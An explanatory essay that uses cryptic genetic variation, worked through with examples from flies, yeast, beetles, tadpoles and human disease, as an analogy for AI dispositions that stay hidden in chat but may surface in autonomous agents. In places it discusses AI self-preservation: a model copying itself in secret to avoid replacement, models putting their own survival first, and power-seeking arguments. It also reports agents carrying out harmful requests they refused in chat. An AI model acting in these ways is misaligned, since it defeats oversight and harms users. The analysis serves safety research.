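# Cryptic variation in AI dispositions, and what autonomy and power may reveal

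## The question, and the five premises behind it

Alzheimer's disease rarely appears before age 65, and most people born before the twentieth century died younger than that. Some of the inherited differences that raise the risk are very old, but for most of human history they had little effect on people's lives.

Cryptic genetic variation is inherited variation that has little or no visible effect in usual conditions but produces visible differences in rare or new ones. The question here is whether AI models vary in a similar way. Most people first encountered language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, as assistants that answer messages. Companies now connect them to payment cards, file systems and servers, and let them work through long tasks with less supervision. Models may differ in what they would do with money, access and authority, and those differences may have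 had almost no chance to show while the models only answered messages. If so, the new conditions could bring out behaviour that nobody had seen, and that behaviour would become common as the conditions became ordinary.

A system's disposition is what it tends to do under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions have occurred. No published work seems to apply the term "cryptic genetic variation" to the dispositions of AI models. The comparison is an inference from work in genetics, machine learning and philosophy, most of it done for other purposes.

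### Genotype, phenotype and selection

An organism's genotype is its full hereditary information, and its phenotype is its set of observable traits, including behaviour. The phenotype depends on both the genotype and the environment. For example, two plants with different genes may grow to the same height in good soil but to quite different heights in a drought. Variation in a trait is heritable to the extent that genetic differences account for the differences between individuals, and that extent depends on the environment. The two plants show no heritable variation in height in good soil but a good deal in the drought, even though their genes have not changed.

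Selection needs heritable variation. *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophy paper by Boudry and Friederich on AI and evolution, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass that advantage or disadvantage on to their offspring. When all three hold, helpful traits tend to become more common and harmful ones less common.

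A gene variant escapes this process for as long as it has no effect. Suppose a rare variant reduces its carriers' offspring by a tenth during a famine and has no effect at other times. About seven famines would halve the variant's frequency. If a famine comes once in a hundred generations, halving takes about seven hundred generations, during which chance or new mutations may well undo the loss. If famine becomes permanent, halving takes about seven generations, but every carrier is affected from the start. Many organisms also have traits that resist genetic and environmental disturbance, a property called canalization, which hides still more variation.

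### How developers make and choose a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how developers produce one. They collect and filter data from across the internet. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then adapts the base model to a use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, sometimes based on human ratings. They alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them.

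Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that aims to shape a model's conduct, such as teaching it to refuse to help someone build a weapon. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) points out that the leading methods mostly work by comparing two texts the model wrote in reply to one short prompt. Much of the testing also uses short prompts. A typical assessment of a model's values describes a situation in a few lines and asks the model what it would do.

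Developers next build the model into a system by adding other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful content. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. Developers launch the system, watch what users report, and update it, usually without repeating the pretraining, so a new version often starts from an older one's weights. Traits can also pass between models by distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

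Dispositions can enter at any of these stages. Choices about pretraining data already have a large effect on what a system tends to do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Selection continues after launch, as firms retire some models and keep others, and customers move to the ones they like. An opinion essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, goes further and claims that models survive by keeping users engaged, which would need sales and usage figures to support it.

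Researchers dispute whether any of this amounts to natural selection. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, since there are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some of their features. He concluded that selection would favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich grant that the minimal conditions may hold but think the conclusion doesn't follow. Engineers make large changes on purpose and foresee some of the results, and they borrow ideas across competing lines of models, so there is no clean family tree. Boudry and Friederich argue that the better comparison is domestication, in which people choose animals for traits such as docility. A LessWrong post, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, adds that a breeder also controls the environment in which the animals are tested, much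 as developers choose the training text and the tasks.

The domestication picture is more reassuring than Hendrycks's, and probably more accurate for now, but it leaves room for the worry about hidden variation. Breeders choose animals by the behaviour they see. If they see the animals only in the yard, they select for good behaviour there, and how the animals would behave elsewhere depends on how closely the yard resembles the rest of the world.

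### The chat assistant and the agent

For a language model, the yard has mostly been the chat setting, where it answers a person's messages. In the agentic setting, it pursues a task over many steps with tools that change things in the world. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for such systems, defines an autonomous agent as a language model that keeps a persistent state across interactions, plans several steps toward a user's goal, calls outside tools to carry out the plan, and acts without a person's approval at every step. Chatbots lack the tools and persistent state this definition requires. In practice the line is blurry, since ChatGPT has web access, so it is more useful to ask how agentic a system is.

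The question can be framed using three properties that Stein (2026) separates in *How are AI agents used?*: autonomy (how much the agent does without direction), goal complexity (how far it can break down and pursue a high-level aim) and action space (what it is able to do). A user's settings largely determine autonomy, so the same coding agent may stop for permission at each step or run through a long job from a single prompt. Goal complexity depends on the model and its memory, and the tools define the action space. According to Stein, the model also determines any tendency to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that tendency leads to harm. An agent with a tendency to misbehave that can only analyse data may still deceive its user, but it cannot empty a bank account.

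Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list four ways a model's situation differs when it runs inside an agent rather than answering a question. Its inputs are long and messy, its outputs become actions, it must deal with the results of those actions, and the surrounding software prompts it to plan and remember. They illustrate the first difference with a model that, in a test, might be told that its developer will replace it tomorrow, that it can copy itself in secret, and that it must say whether it will. An agent working in that company would instead receive chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival's product, a folder of deployment instructions and, somewhere among them, a cheerful email about tomorrow's update. It would have to put the facts together and recognize the moral choice itself, without a list of options.

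Models do seem to behave differently as agents than in chat. The same authors cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even though users had not tried to trick them into complying. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and that nobody knows how large the gap is in general.

The shift toward agentic AI use is easier to measure, though only roughly. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The share of use that went to tools for acting, rather than reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65%. He had to infer use from downloads, which mostly reflect what software developers try out, so the figures are weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Agents are at an earlier stage in spending money. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing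 to keep up* describes personal assistants that can now pay with their users' cards, but card purchases by AI are still few, and JPMorgan Chase has been blocking them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, covered in Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026), requires the user to approve each purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan.

### The argument in five premises

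With these terms in place, the argument about AI comes down to five claims.

1. Variation: models differ in how they would act if they had autonomy and power.
2. Concealment: those differences barely show in the chat setting.
3. Accumulation: developers and users do not weed out what they do not see, so hidden dispositions build up from one model to the next.
4. Release: autonomy and power make the hidden differences show.
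5. Spread: once agents routinely hold money, infrastructure access and authority, the behaviour becomes common.

The five premises leave open whether the behaviour is good or bad. Hidden genetic variation can turn out to be useful when conditions change, and an AI model might prove unexpectedly scrupulous with someone else's money. The worry is justified only if some of the behaviour is harmful and the harmful part is large enough to matter.

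The worry could survive even if the premise about variation were false. If every model had the same hidden disposition, chat could still conceal it and power could still release it. An older argument, made by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also doesn't require models to differ. They argued that self-preservation and resources are useful for almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to seek them whatever their history. There is also a little evidence that models do vary, though a sceptic could expect the leading companies' models to act much alike because they are built with much the same data and methods. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports an experiment that gave agents open-ended freedom. Agents on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 models set themselves projects in all six runs, while agents on Anthropic's Opus took up philosophical inquiry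 in all three. Nine runs are very few, and philosophical inquiry is not misconduct. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) is more relevant, since some models in its simulation put their own survival first and others gave up resources for the group.

The argument depends more heavily on the concealment premise. Someone who thinks that a model's chat answers are a fair guide to its conduct as an agent can accept that models differ and still reject most of what follows. On that view, developers would see the differences and could act on them, so there would be no reason to expect hidden differences to accumulate, and greater autonomy or power would have none to reveal. The case for concealment starts with logic. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that, for language models in general, behaviour in the conditions that were tested does not settle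 which disposition produced it. Two models can give the same answers in every test and behave differently elsewhere. This shows that concealment is possible, but experiments have to show how often it happens.

The other premises can hold even if hidden differences don't accumulate. Each round of training might reshuffle dispositions so thoroughly that nothing hidden survives into the next model. The amount of hidden difference would then depend only on what each round of training produces, and agents could still reveal it. Accumulation matters for whether the problem grows over time. It is also the premise that relies most on biology, and we are only inferring that hidden dispositions build up for the same reason as hidden gene variants.

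The release premise fails if autonomy and power leave conduct unchanged or bring out only harmless quirks, and then there is nothing harmful to spread. The spread premise can fail even if release holds. A person might accept that some models would misuse authority but expect few to get the chance. Exposure, the share of cases in which the revealing condition is present, depends on decisions by users, banks and regulators. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of deployers limited their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Firms can also withdraw a model that behaves badly. However, many agents run on the same few models, and Stein notes that a fault in one widely used model reaches every agent that depends on it. A model can also reach millions of users in the week of its launch, whereas a gene variant needs generations to become common.

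That last difference is a reminder that the argument is an analogy. Experiments on flies or worms can show that hidden variation exists in flies or worms, but they don't support any of the five claims about AI, each of which needs its own evidence. Another difference is more encouraging: a developer can give a model control of a simulated bank and watch what it does before launch, whereas no ancient population could arrange a trial famine to find out which of its members would suffer. Such tests are expensive and hard to make realistic. And as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young observe, outside companies can put a launched model into many agent systems that its developer neither built nor controls.

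## How genetic variation stays hidden and how it is released

Biologists test for hidden genetic variation in the laboratory by exposing organisms to unfamiliar conditions. They heat fly pupae, treat yeast cells with drugs or give tadpoles a food their ancestors never ate, and then check whether individuals that used to look alike still do. The work grew out of an old puzzle about why a population would already contain variants useful in an environment it had never encountered. By 1941 the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and a few others had proposed that populations carry hidden mutations that did nothing noticeable when they arose, and that some of these turn out to help when circumstances change.

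### What makes variation cryptic

Many gene variants have effects that depend on the environment or on which other genes the organism carries, and cryptic genetic variation is a special case of this. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, use the term "conditional neutrality" for a variant that changes a trait in one environment and does nothing in another. Such a variant counts as cryptic when the conditions that reveal its effect have been rare or absent in the population's history, which keeps selection from acting on it.

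Cryptic variation can mean a single hidden variant or the total hidden variation in a trait. A geneticist can detect hidden variation without knowing which genes are involved, by measuring how much of the trait's variation is heritable, changing the conditions, and measuring again. If the heritable part grows, some genetic variation was hidden under the original conditions, even if the trait already varied.

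Cryptic variation is easy to confuse with new mutation, but cryptic variants exist before the conditions change. If heat damaged genes at random and deformed flies resulted, the heat would have created new variation rather than released existing variation. The two are hard to tell apart, and a long dispute about fruit flies concerns which of them occurred.

Plasticity also differs from cryptic variation. Biologists call the trait values that one genotype produces across a range of environments its reaction norm, and they usually draw it as a line on a graph. The trait is plastic if the line isn't flat. If good soil makes every genotype in a population taller by the same amount, height is plastic, but no new differences between individuals appear. Cryptic variation requires lines that lie close together in usual conditions and spread apart in rare ones.

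Robustness is the tendency of organisms to develop normally despite disturbance. Paaby and Gibson give the example of animals that grow symmetric, well-coordinated organs across wide ranges of temperature and nutrition. A robust trait may have hidden genetic variants or none, as in a field of hardy clones. A variant can also stay hidden without robustness, as when a difference in the ability to digest some food has no effect in a population that never eats it.

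Vulva formation in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a well-studied robust trait. Six cells on the worm's underside can form the vulva, and in normal conditions exactly three do. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* (Duveau and Félix, 2012) compares the standard laboratory strain with a wild one and finds that a signal directing these cells differs about twofold in strength between them. Both strains still use three cells, but when the researchers put the same damaging mutation into both, the laboratory strain used far fewer cells than the wild one.

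Conditional effects like these seem to be common, at least for gene activity. Paaby and Gibson cite a survey of worms grown at different temperatures. Of 308 genetic differences that altered the activity of genes elsewhere in the genome, 59% did so at only one temperature, compared with 8% of 188 differences that altered the activity of a nearby gene. Many changes in gene activity don't affect the animal, though, so the survey gives an upper bound on how much of this variation could affect it when conditions change.

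### More spread, or a moved average

A simple model shows how lines that fan apart can produce extreme individuals. Suppose a genotype's trait value z depends on the environment E along a straight line:

z = a + bE

Here a is the value in usual conditions, where E = 0, and b is the slope, which sets how strongly the genotype responds as conditions depart from the usual. Genotypes differ in both. The standard rule for the variance of a sum then gives the variance among genotypes in any environment:

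Var(z) = Var(a) + 2E Cov(a,b) + E² Var(b)

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The covariance, Cov(a,b), is positive if genotypes with high values in usual conditions also tend to have steep slopes, and negative if they tend to have shallow or falling ones. When E is zero, only Var(a) remains, so differences in slope contribute nothing, however large they are. Their contribution grows with the square of E.

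For example, suppose Var(a) is 0.01 and Var(b) is 0.25, with no covariance, and both follow a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose also that something noticeable, such as a deformity, happens only when z is above 2. In usual conditions the standard deviation is 0.1, so the threshold is twenty standard deviations from the mean and almost nobody passes it. At E = 2 the variance is 0.01 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.01. The standard deviation is now about 1, so the threshold is about two standard deviations away and 2.3% of the population passes it. The mean has not moved, and an equal share of the population is now below −2.

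More extreme conditions push more individuals over the threshold, but never more than half if the distribution is symmetric around a mean of zero. In that case, the share above 2 always equals the share below −2, so neither can exceed one half. The table compares this population with one whose average slope is 1 instead of 0, so that its mean rises as conditions change.

| Environment (E) | Standard deviation | Share above 2, average slope 0 | Share above 2, average slope 1 |
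|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | almost none | almost none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.004% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 34% | 95% |

At E = 0 the two populations look identical. They later differ because of a tendency that members of a population share, which a study of differences between individuals could miss.

The limit of one half depends on symmetry. In a lopsided enough population, a majority can cross the threshold without any change in the mean. Suppose 60% of genotypes have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −3. The average slope is still zero, but at E = 2 the 60% all reach a value of about 4 and pass the threshold.

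This matters for any claim that something hidden will become common, whether about a disease in modern human populations or about AI agents. Evenly spread hidden differences would make a minority of AI models misbehave under new conditions. For most models to misbehave, they would generally have to lean the same way. A few models could still account for most of the misbehaviour in the world if they were also the most widely used, but that would reflect their market share, not how common the disposition is among models.

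Because of the covariance term, a new environment can also hide differences. If Var(a) and Var(b) are both 0.25 and the covariance is −0.2, the variance falls from 0.25 at E = 0 to 0.10 at E = 1, because genotypes that started high fall back towards the rest. It then rises to 0.45 at E = 2, where the lines have crossed and spread out again.

### How hidden variants build up

Hidden variants can accumulate simply because selection rarely gets a chance to remove them. Consider a haploid organism, one that carries a single copy of each gene. Mutation turns a small fraction μ of the gene copies into a harmful variant each generation. Carriers leave a fraction s fewer offspring when the revealing condition is present, and the condition is present in a fraction f of cases. This f is the exposure. If the variant's frequency is q, selection removes about f × s × q of the gene copies each generation.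 The frequency stops rising when removal matches supply, so that μ = fsq, or

q ≈ μ/(fs)

The famine variant reduces its carriers' offspring by a tenth during a famine. If mutation produces it in one gene copy per 100,000 each generation, it would settle at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 under permanent famine, but at 1 in 100 with one famine every hundred generations. In the second case, each famine removes copies of the variant equal to a thousandth of all gene copies, which is what mutation has added since the last famine. If famine then becomes permanent, one individual in a hundred is affected at first instead of one in ten thousand, and selection needs about 44 generations to bring the variant down to twice the frequency at which it will settle.

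The formula fails when exposure is very low. In any finite population, some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, which makes variants more or less common, a process called genetic drift. Drift overwhelms selection once fs falls below roughly 1/N, where N is the size of the breeding population. For the famine variant in a population of 10,000, that happens when famine comes less often than about once in a thousand generations. Below that rate, chance eliminates most such variants and spreads a few to a large part of the population. In organisms with two copies of each gene, a variant can also stay hidden because it is recessive, meaning that it has no effect in individuals with only one copy of it.

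Some evidence suggests that genes used only occasionally carry more variation. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (2019) examined genes that were silent throughout the life cycle of a social microbe and presumably active in some other condition. These genes varied more between individuals than regularly used genes, as weakened selection predicts. They also had more of the DNA changes that leave the protein unaltered, so weaker selection on the proteins cannot be the whole explanation.

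A hidden variant may also spread because it has a useful effect elsewhere. Duveau and Félix traced about half of the difference between their two worm strains to a single gene, *nath-10*. The laboratory strain's version probably arose after people began culturing the strain. It has no visible effect on a normal vulva, but it changes how many offspring the worms have and how soon, and it clearly won in competition experiments under laboratory conditions. Its hidden effect on the vulva spread with it. The formula above assumes that selection doesn't favor the variant, so it would badly underestimate how common this one became.

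Another explanation for hidden variation is that organisms evolve ways to suppress its effects. In the 1940s, the British biologist Conrad Waddington noticed that wild animals of one species look very similar, even though their genes and surroundings differ. He reasoned that if departures from the usual form are harmful, selection favours any mechanism that dampens them. Traits then become canalized, so many different genotypes produce the same result.

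Some of these mechanisms protect a single trait. For example, one stretch of DNA that controls a fruit fly gene is mostly unnecessary in good conditions but keeps development normal in the heat. Other mechanisms, which biologists call capacitors after the electrical component that stores charge, could suppress the effects of many variants throughout the genome at once. A capacitor would matter much more, because disabling it would expose the effects of all those variants.

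### Waddington's flies

Waddington tested his idea by heating fruit fly pupae. Some of the flies that emerged had altered wing veins. He bred from those flies, heated their offspring, and repeated this over many generations. Eventually some flies developed the altered veins without heat. He got a similar result with ether, which makes some fly embryos grow one body part in place of another.

Waddington thought the flies already differed in hidden variants affecting the veins, and that heat was strong enough to overcome the canalization that hid them. His explanation did not require the flies to inherit a change their parents had acquired, although they seem at first to have done so. *Transposons, environmental changes, and heritable induced phenotypic variability* (2014) calls this apparent inheritance one of the most striking cases of its kind.

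As a toy example, suppose a fly's veins change when its score reaches 10. Each of many hidden variants adds 1 to the score, heat adds 4, and ordinary flies carry between two and seven of the variants. No fly reaches 10 without heat, but flies with six or seven variants reach it when heated. Breeding from those flies brings their variants together in new combinations, and after enough generations some offspring carry ten. Those offspring have altered veins even without heat, which was needed at the start only to show Waddington which flies to breed from.

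Waddington called the process genetic assimilation. It can make the effects of release lasting, because a trait that first appears only under stress can become a fixed part of the population if selection for it continues. Waddington did the selecting himself, so his experiments could not show how often this happens in nature.

### Hsp90, and whether the variation was there all along

Waddington's account had no molecular mechanism until 1998, when Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist published experiments on Hsp90, a chaperone protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes. Hsp90 interacts directly or indirectly with about a tenth of all the proteins in a cell. They found that fruit flies with reduced Hsp90 developed a wide range of abnormalities in their wings, eyes and legs. Which abnormality appeared depended on the strain of fly, as expected if each strain has its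 own hidden variants. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich, 2016) describes later experiments that found the same effect in yeast and the plant *Arabidopsis*.

Hsp90 looked like the general buffer that the theory required. It could plausibly hide mutations, since a slightly misshapen protein might still work with help in folding. It could also plausibly release them. Heat and other stresses damage many proteins at once, and the damaged proteins occupy Hsp90, leaving less for its usual work. Every individual in the population would then lose some buffering at the same time, just when conditions had changed.

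Carey, Gorman and Rutherford (2006), in *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change*, studied one of the abnormalities, a deformed eye. They began with one deformed male and three or four normal females, then bred some lines for the deformity and others against it. Between 28% and 52% of flies in the lines bred for it were deformed, compared with about 1% or fewer in the others. The deformity persisted after the lines had lost the Hsp90 mutation that first exposed it, much as Waddington's altered veins had persisted without the heat.

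Critics had argued that such large deformities must harm their bearers and so could never matter in evolution. Carey and colleagues compared the lines in eight tests of survival, fertility and competition and found no consistent difference. But all the selected flies carried another mutation that impairs vision, so a deformed eye could do little further harm to their sight, and the researchers could imagine no environment in which the deformity would help.

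A more basic objection was that the variation might be new. Transposons are stretches of DNA that can move around the genome, and they may disable a gene when they land in it. In the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, small RNA molecules help keep transposons inactive, and Hsp90 is part of that system. Reducing Hsp90 could therefore activate transposons and cause new mutations, which would be heritable and look just like released variation.

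*The "Special" crystal-Stellate System in Drosophila melanogaster Reveals Mechanisms Underlying piRNA Pathway-Mediated Canalization* (2011) describes an abnormal fly from a stock with defective Hsp90 and traces the abnormality to a transposon that had landed in a gene called *noc*. This is direct evidence that a transposon can cause such an abnormality, but one fly doesn't show how often that happens. The paper claims that transposons explain the abnormalities at least in part, in addition to buffering. *Silencing of Transposable Elements by piRNAs in Drosophila*, a 2017 review, goes much further and judges new insertions the more likely cause.

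*Hsp90 depletion goes wild* (2012) replies that the flies in Rutherford and Lindquist's experiments had lost about half their Hsp90 activity, while mobilizing transposons seems to require a much larger loss. Part of the evidence comes from *piwi*, a gene that belongs to the silencing system and works together with Hsp90. In a strain prone to growths on the eye, mothers with only one working copy of *piwi* had many more affected offspring, but their transposons were no more active than usual. One working copy therefore seems enough to keep transposons silent but not enough to keep the variants hidden. *The Role of HSP90 in Preserving the Integrity of Genomes Against Transposons* (2021), another review, treats the two mechanisms as complementary.

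### Small eyes in flour beetles

Repeating an experiment can help distinguish old variants from new mutations, because a variant that was already in the population can turn up repeatedly, while transposons should land in different places each time. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, made this comparison in red flour beetles. In one experiment they lowered Hsp90 in male pupae by interfering with its gene, and in others they fed larvae a drug that blocks the protein.

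Both treatments led to beetles with small eyes, which nobody had seen in that population before. At the higher dose of the drug, 39 of 764 offspring had small eyes, and two repeats produced the same trait at lower rates in the next generation. In the gene experiment, small eyes appeared among the treated males' grandchildren in only two of 15 families, but in about a quarter of the beetles in those two. That is the proportion expected when both parents carry a single copy of a recessive variant. The small eyes were less than half the normal size and had about 75% fewer facets.

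When the researchers crossed small-eyed beetles from the two treatments, all the offspring had small eyes. This suggests that the same gene is responsible in both lines, and transposons are unlikely to have hit the same spot twice by chance. DNA sequencing pointed to one region of the genome in each line, containing a gene called *atonal* that the eye needs to develop. Suppressing *atonal* in normal beetles produced the same small eyes, and lowering Hsp90 by half reduced the gene's activity by about 70%. Sayed and colleagues haven't found the exact change in the DNA. They suspect it lies in a nearby sequence that controls the gene, because they found no difference in the gene itself that would alter its protein.

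The trait was also useful under constant light, where small-eyed pairs had 24.3 offspring on average and their normal-eyed siblings had 18.3. With ordinary days and nights, the averages were about equal, at 21.0 and 20.4. An insect that lives in human food stores could well encounter constant light. Because the loss of Hsp90 had exposed the trait, the condition that reveals a variant need not be the one that makes it useful.

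This is probably the best case so far of old variation being released in an animal, but it isn't a clean example of release by removing a buffer. The treated males' offspring already had normal Hsp90 activity, and the small eyes appeared a generation later. The researchers bred one line from each treatment using only small-eyed beetles. The line from the drug treatment still produced an occasional normal-eyed beetle, and drugs that alter the chemical packaging of DNA made normal eyes more common in both lines. Sayed and colleagues conclude that changes in this packaging, which parents can sometimes pass on, help to control the trait. A simpler explanation is that carriers of a recessive variant happened to mate, since the experiments used modest numbers of pairs. The repeats make chance a poor explanation, though perhaps not an impossible one.

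### What past selection does to the evidence

Even if the released variants are old, that does not show that Hsp90 evolved to suppress mutations or that it generally does so. In wild populations, selection tends to remove mutations with visible harmful effects and leave those that happen to be hidden in usual conditions. Removing Hsp90 will therefore reveal many variants whose effects it was hiding, because those are the ones that survived.

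Distinguishing buffering from filtering by selection requires mutations that selection has barely affected. *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) used 94 lines of baker's yeast that an earlier team had bred from one ancestor to collect such mutations. The earlier team had continued each line from a single colony picked at random, regardless of how well it was growing, and had repeated this a hundred times. After about 2,000 generations, each line had around four single-letter mutations and a larger number of changes in repetitive stretches of DNA. The mutations showed no sign of selection.

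The team grew every line with and without a drug that inhibits Hsp90, at a dose that hardly affected growth. They photographed the cells under automated microscopes and condensed 132 measurements of shape and size into 29 composite traits. With the drug, the lines became significantly more alike in seven traits and significantly more different in none. If Hsp90 protected cells against new mutations, inhibiting it should have made the lines more different. On balance, Hsp90 had been amplifying the effects of new mutations.

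They then ran the same experiment on four collections of strains from outside the laboratory. One consisted of ale yeasts, one came from habitats around the world, and two came from a related wild species in English soil. Here the drug tended to increase the differences in all four collections, as it had in earlier studies. The natural strains had far more genetic diversity than the 94 laboratory lines, yet without the drug their cells were not much more varied in shape, which suggests that selection had removed most of the genetic variation with visible effects.

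The ancestor of the 94 lines might simply have reacted oddly to the drug, so the team also tested 78 offspring of a cross between two very different natural strains. The offspring's individual variants had been through selection, but their particular combinations had not. The drug again tended to make the offspring more alike. A second, chemically unrelated Hsp90 inhibitor had nearly the same effects on the mutation lines as the first.

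In all the collections, though, the drug's most common effect was to change the order of the strains rather than to increase or reduce their spread. A strain with unusually large cells might become average while an average strain became unusual, so individual strains changed a lot even where the overall spread did not.

The straight-line model can reproduce the contrast between new and old variation. E = 0 stands for normal Hsp90 and E = 1 for inhibited Hsp90. Suppose that new mutations give Var(a) = 1, Var(b) = 0.25 and a covariance of −0.3. Inhibiting Hsp90 then reduces the variance in shape from 1 to 0.65. Now suppose that selection, acting while Hsp90 works normally, removes strains far from the usual shape until Var(a) is 0.01. If the values follow bell curves, Var(b) among the remaining strains is about 0.16 and the covariance is close to zero. Inhibiting Hsp90 in these strains raises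 the variance from 0.01 to about 0.165, more than sixteenfold. Inhibition has the same effect on any given strain in both cases, so the results differ only because selection changed which strains are present.

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues question whether released variation implies an evolved buffer, not whether cryptic variation exists in nature or can matter for evolution and disease. Their evidence is limited to one protein and to the shapes of yeast cells, although an earlier, similar experiment on a different suspected buffer in yeast supported the same conclusion. Schell and colleagues propose calling Hsp90 a "global modifier", a gene that changes the effects of many others, whether by increasing or reducing them.

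The same inference could go wrong with AI. If developers discard models that behave badly in chat, the remaining models will resemble one another in chat and differ mainly in ways that chat does not bring out. When those differences appear in agentic settings, people might conclude that safety training had been acting as a buffer that those settings removed, even if filtering alone had produced the pattern.

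### When a new environment releases nothing

Experiments that disable a protein or kill a cell are more severe than the changes that the populations biologists study have usually experienced. A fairer test of how often hidden variation is released is to put organisms into conditions that are new to them but still within the natural range. Johansson, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints increases the alignment between evolvability*, did this with day length in a European damselfly.

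The insects use day length to tell how much of the summer is left. The researchers collected eggs in Sweden and Poland and raised more than a thousand larvae individually. They raised some families from each region under northern summer day lengths and others under southern ones. Neither group had experienced the other's day length for thousands of generations. Across all the traits together, the novel day length did not increase genetic variation. Southern insects seemed to vary more in how fast they developed under northern days, but northern insects showed no similar increase under southern days.

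Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that the study would have missed small effects. They also suggest a reason for the result. Populations in both regions still time their growth by day length, so selection may never have stopped acting on the genes involved, even if the day length itself is new to the insects.

The same paper reports that two meta-analyses, which pool many earlier experiments, also found little effect. Wood and Brodie found no significant effect of novelty on the pattern of genetic variation, and Noble and colleagues found that the total amount was on average no larger in new environments than in old ones. Wood and Brodie thought their result might be due to the lack of an objective measure of novelty. An average near zero could also result from rises in some cases and falls in others. In *Two common, often coexisting grassland plant species differ in their evolutionary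 potential* (2023), for example, drought increased the total genetic variance in red clover but did not change the genetic make-up of traits in a neighbouring grass.

The same new condition can sometimes increase the heritable share of variation in one setting and reduce it in another. Terry, Nesta and colleagues (2026), in *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation*, raised eastern spadefoot toad tadpoles on either their usual food or shrimp, which is new to them. They kept the tadpoles in groups of three or eight, with as much food as they could eat. The shrimp diet raised the heritable share of variation in gut length from 0.27 to 0.66 in the groups of eight, but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.24 in the groups of three. Body size and jaw muscles followed the same pattern, though less strongly.

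The estimates come from only eight families, so the exact figures are unreliable. The published p-values are very small, but they come from comparing thousands of resampled versions of the same data, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. If the pattern holds up, an experimenter who tested the new food only in uncrowded tanks would conclude that the food hides variation.

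## Late-onset disease and obesity as human examples

Human living conditions have changed greatly within a few generations, though not in a controlled experiment like those on tadpoles. Most people in rich countries now reach old age, food is cheap, and daily life takes little physical effort. Meanwhile, some diseases have become much more common, too quickly for new mutations to explain the rise. Old gene variants could have contributed in two ways.

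The effects of genetic variants can become more visible in a population in two ways. The first is that more people live to the age at which a variant acts. A 70-year-old carrier runs the same risk as one did two centuries ago, but there are many more carriers of that age. The second is that the environment changes so that the same genes matter more. In that case, two 16-year-olds with different genes differ more in weight today than they would have in 1960. The release premise of the argument about AI could refer to either process, but the two work differently and call for different evidence.

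### Variants that act late in life

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system. One copy of the variant is enough to cause it, so the variant can't pass through generations without causing disease, as a recessive one can. We might therefore expect selection to have made it extremely rare. According to *Aging as a multifactorial disorder with two stages*, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane reasoned that the disease is relatively common because its symptoms appear only in mid-life, after many carriers have already had children. Each of their children has an even chance of inheriting the variant.

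The formula for harmful variants, q ≈ μ/(fs), also works for a dominant variant in humans, because almost every carrier has just one copy. As a hypothetical example, suppose mutation produces a fatal variant in one gene copy per 100,000 each generation. If the disease killed every carrier in childhood, the variant would exist only as new mutations, at a frequency of 1 in 100,000. If it killed carriers after they had already had 95% of the children they would otherwise have had, fs would be 0.05 and the variant would settle at 1 in 5,000, so acting later would make it twenty times as common.

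Another British biologist, Peter Medawar, applied the same logic to ageing in general. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* recounts his point that new mutations arise constantly and more of them are harmful than beneficial. Selection acts only weakly against those that do harm only late in life, so they accumulate over generations. On this view, ageing is largely the combined effect of such mutations.

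*Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* gives two reasons why selection weakens with age. People are always less likely to reach a later age than an earlier one, because they may die of something else first. And in a growing population, a child born later makes up a smaller share of the total. If the population grows by 1% a year, a child born when its parent is 40 counts for about 18% less than one born when the parent is 20. A variant that helps its carriers when they are young and harms them when they are old can spread, much as the *nath-10* variant did among laboratory worms despite its hidden effect on the vulva.

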